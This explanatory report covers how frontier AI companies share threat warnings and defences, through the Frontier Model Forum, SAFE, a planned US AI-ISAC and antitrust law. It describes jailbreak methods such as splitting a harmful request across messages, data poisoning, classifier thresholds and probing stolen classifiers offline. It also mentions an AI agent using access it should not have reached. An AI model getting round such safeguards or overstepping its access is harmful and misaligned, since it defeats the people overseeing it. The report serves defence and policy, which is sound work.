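# Sharing threat intelligence and sharing mitigations among AI companies

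## Who shares what in the AI industry

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models, compete but also warn one another about danger. If someone finds a way to make one company's chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen, the same trick may well work on a rival's. Since March 2025, six large developers have had a formal agreement to share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. A wider group of technology companies has proposed its own channel, and the US government has planned one and built another.

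Threat intelligence is information about a danger: who is attacking, by what method, through which flaw, or what harmful thing a model can do. A mitigation is anything that detects, blocks or reduces the danger. A shopkeeper who tells the shop next door that someone is paying with forged twenties is sharing threat intelligence. Lending the neighbour an ultraviolet lamp that reveals the forgeries is sharing a mitigation. Without the lamp, the neighbour can still check twenties more closely, but will be slower and will miss some forgeries.

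### What protects a deployed model

A company that releases a commercial model usually relies on several layers of protection, because each one sometimes fails.

One layer of protection is trained into the model. Developers reward the model during training for refusing harmful requests, so it will usually refuse to write ransomware, for example. Because this is a learned tendency rather than a hard rule, an unusual enough request can get past it. Many companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that check what the user types or what the main model writes, and flag or block anything that looks harmful. Retraining a classifier costs less than retraining the main model, so it is a convenient way to respond to new tricks. But a classifier that is set too strictly also blocks legitimate requests, such as a chemistry student's questions.

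Account checks screen users rather than text. A company can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, limit its riskiest features to customers it has vetted, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Monitoring is slower. Staff and software review past traffic for patterns that no single conversation shows, such as forty new accounts working on the same piece of malware. Monitoring does catch serious cases. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a cyberattack, which Anthropic detected through its own monitoring, in which the human attackers only supervised and left the rest to AI.

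The most familiar attack on an AI model is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak may present a harmful request as fiction or split it into pieces that look harmless. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text where a developer will collect training data, hoping the model will learn a hidden flaw from it. Other attackers, instead of manipulating the model, use stolen or fake accounts or try to break into the company's computers. Most of these attempts leave traces that security staff call indicators, such as a pattern of sign-ups, a network address, or a hash of a prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets another company recognise the same prompt without reading it.

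### Consortia and ISACs

Other industries have long exchanged indicators. A consortium is a standing group of companies that do so under agreed rules on who may join, what members may pass on and what recipients may do with it. The best-known form in security is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) explains that ISACs act as central hubs for the owners and operators of one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare. A bank that spots a new phishing campaign sends the details to the finance sector's ISAC, whose analysts check them and alert the other banks. In return for sharing a little, the bank learns what the other members have seen.

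The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three activities, the first two of which are easily confused. It describes information sharing as continuous, running in several directions and dependent on trust. It defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body after a defined event, generally because a law or order requires it. Incident response, in the brief's usage, is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident, and the affected developer's own teams mostly lead it. The FMF has no part in mandatory reporting, as it noted in slides for a US standards workshop two days later.

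The distinction matters in practice because, according to the brief, a company would rationally share less if joining a sharing group exposed it to reporting duties. Under the scheme, the group is responsible for warnings, while mitigation falls mainly to whoever has the problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its founding mandate was to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others with a stake. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's list of announcements.

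On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. Members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the FMF had tried something easier. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the FMF arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about them. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, so the trial required little extra from them. It showed that the FMF could reach the right people, but not yet that rivals would share information they wanted to keep private.

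The agreement covers three categories of information, and the wording has stayed almost the same from the 2025 announcement to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws: anything that may compromise the safety, security or intended functioning of a frontier model. Examples are jailbreaks, data poisoning and adversarial inputs, which attackers craft to make a model go wrong.
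- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members might share the likely culprits, the route of attack or indicators.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities of the models that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattack, and model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act without human direction.

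The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow to bring together the teams that work directly on the gravest risks and spare them less relevant information. For example, a gang that uses a chatbot to write ordinary scam emails would not clearly fit under any of the headings.

All three categories cover dangers, and none covers mitigations. A newly discovered jailbreak fits one of them, but a good filter that a member builds against that jailbreak does not. The agreement does provide for defensive use, since recipients may use what they receive only for a fixed list of safety and security purposes, but on its face it leaves each company to build its own defences.

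Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seem to have shared some mitigations, even though the three categories of their information-sharing channel do not mention them. In February 2026 the FMF's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information in all three categories, ranging from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols sound like mitigations, though the FMF did not describe what was in them. Members had also used the channel to work on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. This work produced test datasets and practice documents on what a model should output in such cases, and guidance of that kind is a mitigation by any ordinary standard.

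It is hard to judge how much companies have shared through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its February update gave no count of items shared and named no case. Its May brief credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. This is partly because a published example could help an attacker, but it means outsiders have only the FMF's own account of its success. The FMF does some of its work publicly, and has published a framework on jailbreaks that is open for public comment until 21 December 2026.

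### Who is outside

In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include any Chinese developer, or Nvidia and the startup Reflection, which both offer open models that anyone can download. An attacker whom all six members have learned to recognise can still use the same method against a company outside the group. Governments and academic researchers do not receive the shared material, although the 2023 mandate named governments. In February the FMF said it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it could share with governments.

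Some of the companies outside have begun to organise. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group of more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses through a system modelled on NASA's for aviation safety. SAFE would notify anyone affected and look for controls that keep failing.

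SAFE differs from the FMF agreement in what it might produce. Its backers' draft lists mitigations that it would publish where appropriate: detection rules, reference configurations, reusable tests and guidance on responding to incidents. It was still a proposal open for comment, so it is evidence of what these companies think they need, but not of what rivals will actually share. The Linux Foundation also wrote that no broadly adopted framework of this kind existed, which is fair because the FMF agreement covers only six firms.

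### The plan for a US AI-ISAC

An ISAC for AI would be the obvious way to reach more companies. The Trump administration proposed one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to spread information about AI security threats across the country's critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

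That oddity brought objections. The information technology sector already has an ISAC, the IT-ISAC, which welcomed the interest in sharing in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* but argued for using existing bodies. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, said on 3 February 2026 that officials also did not want to copy what private groups already did, or to design the AI-ISAC so poorly that industry would later set up a parallel group. Andersen told reporters that the AI-ISAC was then "a pre-decisional memo" with no timeline.

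The federal AI-ISAC had not publicly launched by early December 2026. That year, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) were still urging Homeland Security to set one up so that frontier developers and national security agencies could share threat intelligence. They made the recommendation in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI models. A private body in Florida has used the name since October 2025, when it announced its launch (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025), but it is not the federal centre.

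The sponsor's position has weakened too. AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, a status that brings free federal help, including threat intelligence. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to add AI and put CISA in charge. By November, CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026). The task force has taken up a related problem, how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (EconoTimes, 2026).

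The US government has set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) told the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI developers and infrastructure operators, and it opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can sort them, and the administration wanted developers and essential services to pool their findings and avoid repeating each other's work, as the Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. Gold Eagle includes providers of essential services as well as AI developers, whereas the FMF's members are all AI developers.

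Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in other software, not with attacks on the models, so it is not a substitute for an AI-ISAC. But it does handle remedies. Its tasks include checking reports, deciding which fixes matter most and helping to distribute patches, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The security specialists quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted much of the scheme. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of vulnerability disclosure, warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. The specialists were most supportive of raising awareness of new patches. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said the value was in telling people about a flaw and then what they can do about it.

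Fixes for jailbreaks and hostile accounts are harder to share than software patches. One patch fits every copy of a program, but each AI company has its own model, classifiers and account rules. Some failures have no patch at all. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs discusses AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. He says that when an agent finds and uses access it should not have reached, there is no fix to deploy, and the useful thing to share is the pattern of behaviour. This is a reason to share warnings and let each recipient work out a response. Companies that do so also avoid giving rivals something they paid to develop, and are less likely to breach competition law.

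When AI companies share warnings without remedies, defences take longer to build and companies may repeat each other's work. Even in ordinary software, where remedies are easy to share, the security firm Mandiant found in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after the exploits they were meant to stop. A company that receives only a warning about its model has to reproduce the attack, then design and test a defence, while the attack is already in use. Several other companies may be doing the same work that week, and a small developer may not be able to do it at all. What companies and the public gain and lose from sharing warnings alone may depend on whether the threat is a jailbreak, a hostile account or a dangerous capability.

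## Telling threat intelligence from mitigations

One message can contain both threat intelligence and a mitigation. Suppose a safety engineer gets an email from a counterpart at a rival company. It says that users have found the rival's model will answer a dangerous question if they break it into harmless-looking pieces, and that about forty accounts are now doing so. This information about the users and their accounts is threat intelligence. The email also describes a mitigation: the rival's filter now reads whole conversations instead of one message at a time, and blocks any answer that scores above 0.65.

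A sentence that describes what attackers do, or what a model could do for them, is threat intelligence, while one that describes what defenders do is a mitigation. Sorting by sentence works better than sorting by file, because people who write about an attack usually go on to explain how they stopped it.

A file that mixes threat intelligence with mitigations has to be shared under the strictest rule that applies to any part of it. If the rival's lawyers want to review the filter setting before a competitor sees it, the warning has to wait too, and the forty accounts stay active in the meantime. If the warning were separated from the filter setting, it could go out that afternoon.

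### Where the two differ

If threat intelligence leaks, attackers may learn a new method. They look for such material in papers and for ready-made code. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists searching published research for known weaknesses as a distinct technique. A leak may also alert the original attackers that they have been noticed, so they can change their accounts and methods.

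A leaked mitigation shows attackers what they have to get past. ATLAS advises companies to limit what they publish about the technology inside their products, because attackers can use the details to tailor an attack, according to the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The worst leak would be the classifier itself, because an attacker could then test thousands of wordings unseen on a laptop, whereas probing a live service requires accounts that the company can close. MITRE similarly cautions that capping the number of requests a user may send may not stop an attack run against an offline model.

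The harm a leak does depends on how detailed the information is, as well as on whether it is threat intelligence or a mitigation. "We check outputs as well as inputs" is a mitigation that hardly helps an attacker. A working prompt that nobody can defend against is threat intelligence, and attackers might use it on several companies' models the same day.

Mitigations usually reveal more commercial know-how than threat intelligence does. A company that reports a jailbreak is describing someone else's invention and reveals little about itself except that the jailbreak worked. A classifier contains the results of months of labelling and tuning, and its threshold shows how many legitimate requests the company is willing to block for the sake of safety. Threat intelligence about capabilities of concern is an exception. A company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can troubleshoot expert-level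 virology also tells them how far its research has got.

The evidence on ageing is indirect and comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *STIX v2.1* (2021), the standards body OASIS's specification of a format for exchanging threat data between computers, requires every indicator to have a date from which it is valid and allows an expiry date. A defensive action has neither field. This is a design choice, not a measurement of how quickly information ages, but it fits the way attackers work, since they can change a network address in minutes. A general method of attack, such as splitting up a request, may outlast several generations of models. Mitigations also age when the company replaces the model or attackers adapt, so MITRE advises operators to keep testing and updating their filters.

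Warnings probably transfer between companies better than defences do. When a rival shares a jailbreak, a company can try it on its own model and soon learn whether it works. A defence, however, depends on the system around it. Retraining protects only the retrained model. A classifier that reads plain text could run beside another company's model, but its makers chose its threshold to suit their own traffic. A threshold that suits a coding assistant might block far too many questions at a medical service. This conclusion is based on how the defences work rather than on measurements.

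Recipients can also check many warnings for themselves. They can test a reported jailbreak on their own model, though an accusation against an account is harder to check because the evidence is in the sender's logs. But if a company tells its rivals that a new filter stops 96% of attempts, they cannot confirm it without the filter, the attempts and the company's definition of success. ATLAS similarly grades the maturity of attack techniques ("feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized"), but it labels mitigations by category and stage of development without grading how well they work.

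Claims about dangerous capabilities are also hard for outsiders to check, because a reader can judge a test result only as far as the developer explains how it was obtained. Most frontier developers publish reports on the safety tests of their new models, which lets outsiders review the methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports with the STREAM reporting framework to see what developers include and omit about chemical and biological tests.

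### The line in US law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 distinguishes threat intelligence from mitigations and protects companies that share either. The original definitions are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*).

A *cyber threat indicator* is information "necessary to describe or identify" some feature of a threat. The list of features includes:

- reconnaissance by attackers
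- a method of defeating a security control
- a security vulnerability
- a trick that leads a legitimate user to let an attacker in
- remote control of a system by an intruder
- the harm an incident caused or could cause.

A *defensive measure* is "an action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that someone applies to a computer system or its data to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems without their consent, so a tool for hacking back at an attacker does not count. In 2022 Congress moved the definitions to another section of the same title of the U.S. Code.

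The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives examples of both indicators and defensive measures. Evidence in a company's server logs that a particular address is testing for an unpatched flaw is an indicator. A firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic is a defensive measure. A description of how a system normally runs can also count as an indicator if it is needed to explain how someone broke into the system.

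The Act protects both indicators and defensive measures when companies share them for a cybersecurity purpose, and its protections include an antitrust exemption while the law remains in force. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not expressly require this for defensive measures, but the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice advise companies to review them in the same way because a defensive measure may contain an indicator.

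The two departments explain that the term "indicator" excludes many kinds of sensitive business information because it covers only what is "necessary" to describe the threat. The definition of a defensive measure does not contain that word, so a company that shares a defence has to decide for itself how much know-how to include.

Jailbreaks don't fit these definitions well. A jailbreak looks like a method of defeating a security control, but the U.S. Code defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information. A jailbroken model may explain how to culture a pathogen without exposing private data or being damaged. The Code also excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that "solely" violates a consumer term of service, which may be all a user does by talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer. Using a jailbreak to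 make an AI agent hand over a customer's files plainly goes beyond violating a term of service. Stolen accounts and poisoned training data fit the Act more easily.

A capability of concern may fall outside both definitions. For example, the discovery that a model can help design a biological weapon does not describe an attack on a computer system. Companies may still share information that the Act does not cover, since such sharing is not unlawful in itself, but the Act does not protect them when they do.

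### The line in STIX and ATLAS

Lawyers sort information to find out what the law protects, while STIX is a format for sorting it so that software can use it. OASIS approved version 2.1 as a standard in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). This version represents each piece of intelligence as an object with fixed fields and links the objects to one another.

An *attack pattern* describes a method of attack, such as sending a carefully written email to trick one person. An *indicator* contains a pattern that a machine can search for, such as a file's hash or a list of malicious web domains. A *course of action* describes how to prevent an attack or respond to one. In one OASIS example, an indicator contains the hash of a piece of malware called Poison Ivy, and a link labelled "indicates" connects the indicator to the malware. In another, a course of action explains how to add a filter rule to a network,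 and a link labelled "mitigates" connects it to Poison Ivy.

Each object can carry its own marking, which specifies how recipients may handle it. A company could therefore send an attack pattern to a whole consortium and the matching course of action to only two engineers.

STIX handles threat intelligence and mitigations unequally, though. An indicator must include a detection pattern, which suitable software can run immediately. OASIS calls the course of action a "stub" because it has a name and a text description, but its field for automated instructions is reserved for future use, so a person has to read the remedy and carry it out. The draft corrections in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) add some missing links between courses of action and the problems they fix, but do not add automated instructions.

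This separation has caused practical trouble. OASIS's 2018 proposal *Addition of defined relationship from COA to Indicator* describes someone who wants to send a list of malicious domains to a DNS server, which looks up web addresses, and tell it to block them. At the time, STIX had no direct link between a course of action and an indicator, so the sender had to create dummy objects to connect them. STIX 2.1 has that link, but the instruction itself is still written in prose.

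MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built ATLAS around a similar division. It lists techniques and mitigations separately, with identifiers that begin with AML.T for techniques and AML.M for mitigations. For example, searching for published weaknesses is AML.T0001, and cleaning poisoned material out of training data is AML.M0007. These categories closely match those in STIX. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification*, which covers its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, represents techniques as STIX attack patterns and mitigations as courses of action. CIRCL's copy of ATLAS links mitigations to the techniques they address.

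ATLAS's list of threats has recently grown faster than its list of mitigations. MITRE (2026) reported that one project had helped to develop, update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten mitigations. This does not prove that defenders are falling behind, because one mitigation can counter several techniques. ATLAS mitigations are general. The entry on guardrails, the filters and checks around a generative model, recommends screening prompts and outputs but does not include any company's threshold or training data. MITRE can publish such general advice to everyone because it reveals little about any particular defence.

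### The Frontier Model Forum's covered uses

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement separates what members share, which is information about dangers, from what recipients may do with it. Defences are among the nine permitted purposes, or "covered uses", that the FMF listed in its May 2026 brief.

| Covered use | What a recipient may do with shared information |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and develop indicators or profiles of attackers |
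| Safe development of models | Change training to make a model safer, for example with artificial data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Plan procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study how to develop and test AI responsibly |
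| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix gaps in its own systems |

The limits matter because safety information can have other uses. A member that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may train a filter on it, but may not use it just to make its model better at selling. The table does not call for the member to share the filter it builds with the rival.

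Other Frontier Model Forum (FMF) documents do not keep to the same distinction. The FMF's February update includes "enhanced safety protocols", and its *Privacy Notice* is a clearer example, listing "safety classifiers" alongside security vulnerabilities and threat intelligence among the artefacts on which the sharing framework focuses.

One possible explanation is the wording of the vulnerability category, which in the February update includes "information and artifacts related to jailbreaks". A classifier trained to catch jailbreaks could count as a related artefact. On that reading, members can share a defence without a fourth category if it concerns a listed danger.

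The privacy notice is weaker evidence of what members have exchanged than the February update, which describes, if vaguely, sharing that had already happened. Lawyers write such notices to cover whatever an organisation might handle, and this one does not report that any company has sent a classifier to another. It also does not specify whether "safety classifiers" means working models, the examples used to train them or descriptions of how they behave. These would differ greatly in how useful they would be to a rival and how dangerous a leak would be.

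The FMF also makes general advice on mitigations public. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a July 2025 taxonomy of defences against biological misuse.

### Hard cases

Existing schemes differ on whether a detection signature, which is a rule for recognising an attack, is a mitigation or threat intelligence. US law names signatures in its definition of a defensive measure, so a signature could count as a mitigation. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give the example of a signature that a company loads into its intrusion detection system to catch a campaign of fraudulent emails. OASIS puts the same sort of rule, often written in SNORT or YARA, inside an indicator, so it could also count as threat intelligence.

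Most signatures can be split into two parts. The observable part, such as a hashed prompt or a sender's address, is threat intelligence, and the decision part, such as "suspend the account after three matches in an hour", is a mitigation. If the decision part leaks, attackers learn to stay below three matches an hour. A trained classifier is harder to split because training combines information about attacks with its developers' choices about what to block, so it is safer to treat the whole classifier as a mitigation.

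The role of a jailbreak collection depends on how it is used. As a record of what attackers have tried, it is threat intelligence. If a company runs the collection against its own model, it serves as a test, and if the company trains a filter on the prompts, it becomes material for a mitigation. The FMF's design works well here because the contents fall under vulnerabilities, while testing and training fall under separate covered uses.

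If the sender of a prompt collection adds a column showing which prompts still get past its filter, that column describes a mitigation and needs its own handling rule. A company that trains its filter on the collection should first set some prompts aside for testing, because a high score on prompts used in training may show only that the filter has memorised them.

Evaluation datasets are even harder to classify. One that measures whether a model can help with dangerous biology describes a threat, and its answer key may itself be dangerous. A dataset of dual-use prompts, of the kind the FMF has developed, may also record whether a model should answer each prompt, answer it in part or refuse. Those labels express a company's policy, so they belong with the mitigations even though the prompts do not.

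The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting information from biological tests into three tiers by audience: the public, trusted expert networks, and nobody outside the organization. The tiers are partly a response to information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information spreads. They are separate from the division between threats and mitigations. A general finding about a danger might be fit to publish while the test questions behind it are not, so each item needs to be classified by both type and audience.

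### One report split in two

The email about the split-up question can serve as an example. The case and all its figures are fictional. Company A, which sent the email, writes a threat record for the other members of its consortium:

| Threat record | |
|---|---|
| Method class | Splitting one harmful request across several messages |
| Models affected | Company A's current model and, less often, its previous one; other companies' models untested |
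| Success rate | Current model: 62 of 200 attempts (31%). Previous model: 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Date | First seen 3 November; tested 5 November |
| Confidence | High that the method works, because two teams reproduced it; moderate that the forty accounts belong to one group |
| Handling rule | Safety and security staff at all member companies may use it to test and defend their models. Nobody may pass it outside the group. Company A will review the record after 90 days |

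It describes its response in a separate record:

| Mitigation record | |
|---|---|
| Layer changed | The output classifier, which now reads the whole conversation |
| Threshold | Blocks at a score of 0.65, previously 0.80 |
| Remaining success rate | Current model: 8 of 200 attempts (4%) |
| False alarms | 250 of 50,000 ordinary conversations (0.5%), up from 150 (0.3%) |
| Handling rule | All members may learn which layer changed. Only named classifier engineers may see the figures, and only after Company A's lawyers agree |

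The success rate appears in both records because it means something different in each. Other companies can use the original 31% to judge how urgent the problem is, and the attackers who found the method already know roughly what that rate is. They wouldn't know the remaining 4%. If they learned it, they could expect about one success in 25 attempts and plan roughly how many to make.

Recipients should treat that 4% as a rough estimate, because with eight successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. An increase of 0.2 percentage points in false alarms would mean 2,000 more blocked conversations for every million ordinary ones. The increase might be much larger at a company that serves chemistry students than it was at Company A.

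Neither record includes the prompts. Another company may need a few to reproduce the attack, and Company A could attach them to the threat record under a stricter sharing rule than the summary's. STIX could carry both records, with a marking on each and a "mitigates" link between them. Its attack pattern and course of action objects have no standard field for success rates or false alarms, so Company A would have to put these in the text description or agree on an extension with the other members.

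The threshold is probably the least useful line to share. A score of 0.65 on Company A's classifier has no fixed meaning on another company's, so it would barely help a recipient's defence, though it could help an attacker who had obtained the classifier. The line about the layer, by contrast, reveals little and gives engineers elsewhere a reason to check whether their own filters read one message at a time.

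## What competition law lets rivals exchange

When Company A warns its rivals about forty hostile accounts, each rival decides for itself what to do. If the companies agree that all of them will close the accounts, or that nobody will release a new model until a better filter is ready, they are making a business decision together, which competition law treats much more strictly. This legal distinction is similar to, but not the same as, the one between threat intelligence and mitigations. For example, a company that gives rivals its filter to use or ignore has shared a mitigation without agreeing to limit anything.

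### Exchanging facts and agreeing on a response

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards courts use. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

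The Supreme Court set out the steps of the rule of reason in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition. If the plaintiff shows this, the companies have to show that the agreement also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

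Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and a warning about a jailbreak should pass that test because it contains no information about prices and rivals can still compete over who responds best. Sharing prices or launch dates is riskier. Companies that know these facts about each other can adjust their own plans without discussing a deal, and a court may infer an agreement from what they do next. A company warning rivals that its unreleased model can troubleshoot expert-level virology should therefore leave out the launch date.

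Consortium members add legal risk if they agree to ban the forty accounts. Lawyers call an agreement not to deal with certain customers a group boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se. A gang that writes malware is unlikely to sue, but a legitimate startup might if it lost access to every leading model because of one company's mistake. It is safer to send the list with the evidence and let each company decide for itself.

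### Why a joint delay can look like a cartel

If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it. Economists and courts call such an agreement an output restraint, and it is a standard cartel practice. AI developers that agree to hold back a model also reduce what customers can buy, even if their motive is safety.

Felstead considers coordinated pausing. A developer whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had reduced the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an output restriction. A company that pauses alone avoids this problem, because section 1 requires an agreement. But a company's own commitment can easily lead to an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing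 with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it.

Limits on access raise the same problem. Suppose three developers have similar models that are good at finding software flaws, and each wants to offer its model only to vetted security teams for the first few months. One company's limits achieve little if attackers can use either of the other two models, so all three would have to agree. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such coordination could resemble an output restraint and might be illegal per se. In another example from the article, several companies want to let the government test unreleased models for longer than the voluntary 30 days. Each fears falling behind if it does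 so alone, but an agreement to wait would delay all their products.

A safety motive may not help much in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying the rule of reason judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and do not accept the claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers could try to argue that a short delay benefits competition by producing a better and more trusted product, but they would find it harder to argue that the public is safer when they compete less.

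Four consumers have already brought such a case, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

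The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they cite only press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. This is only their account, but it shows that a company can create evidence against itself by publicly asking for permission and then acting without it.

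### US guidance from 2014 to 2026

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on ordinary cybersecurity threats. In April 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. According to Just Security, the agencies wrote that antitrust law does not stand in the way of companies that share such information for proper reasons, and should not. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

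The statement did not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law, because it described how the agencies themselves intended to enforce the law. It was also written for the cybersecurity of its time. *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, points out that the statement focuses on threat signatures, network addresses and similar items and does not adequately cover jailbreaks, adversarial inputs or data poisoning.

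Congress addressed the first weakness by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act's antitrust exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, covers exchanging threat indicators and defensive measures, as well as helping to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. A company may therefore warn a rival about an intrusion, send the firewall rule that stops it and lend an engineer to install the rule.

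The exemption has conditions, though:

- The companies must be acting for cybersecurity purposes, to deal with a threat to an information system or the information on it.
- They must protect what they share or receive against unauthorised access.
- The recipient must obey any lawful restrictions that the sender places on use or further sharing.
- The sender must first remove unrelated personal information from indicators.

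The third condition gives legal weight to handling rules like Company A's. The Act also gives nobody a right to information just because another company received it, so members can share a sensitive item with only a few others. A separate clause denies protection to price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts, and to exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning". It would be hard for companies to arrange a joint delay without discussing their future plans.

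The first condition is the main difficulty for AI companies, because a jailbreak may not threaten an information system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but still recommends an explicit AI provision. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He similarly said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but that an update would help.

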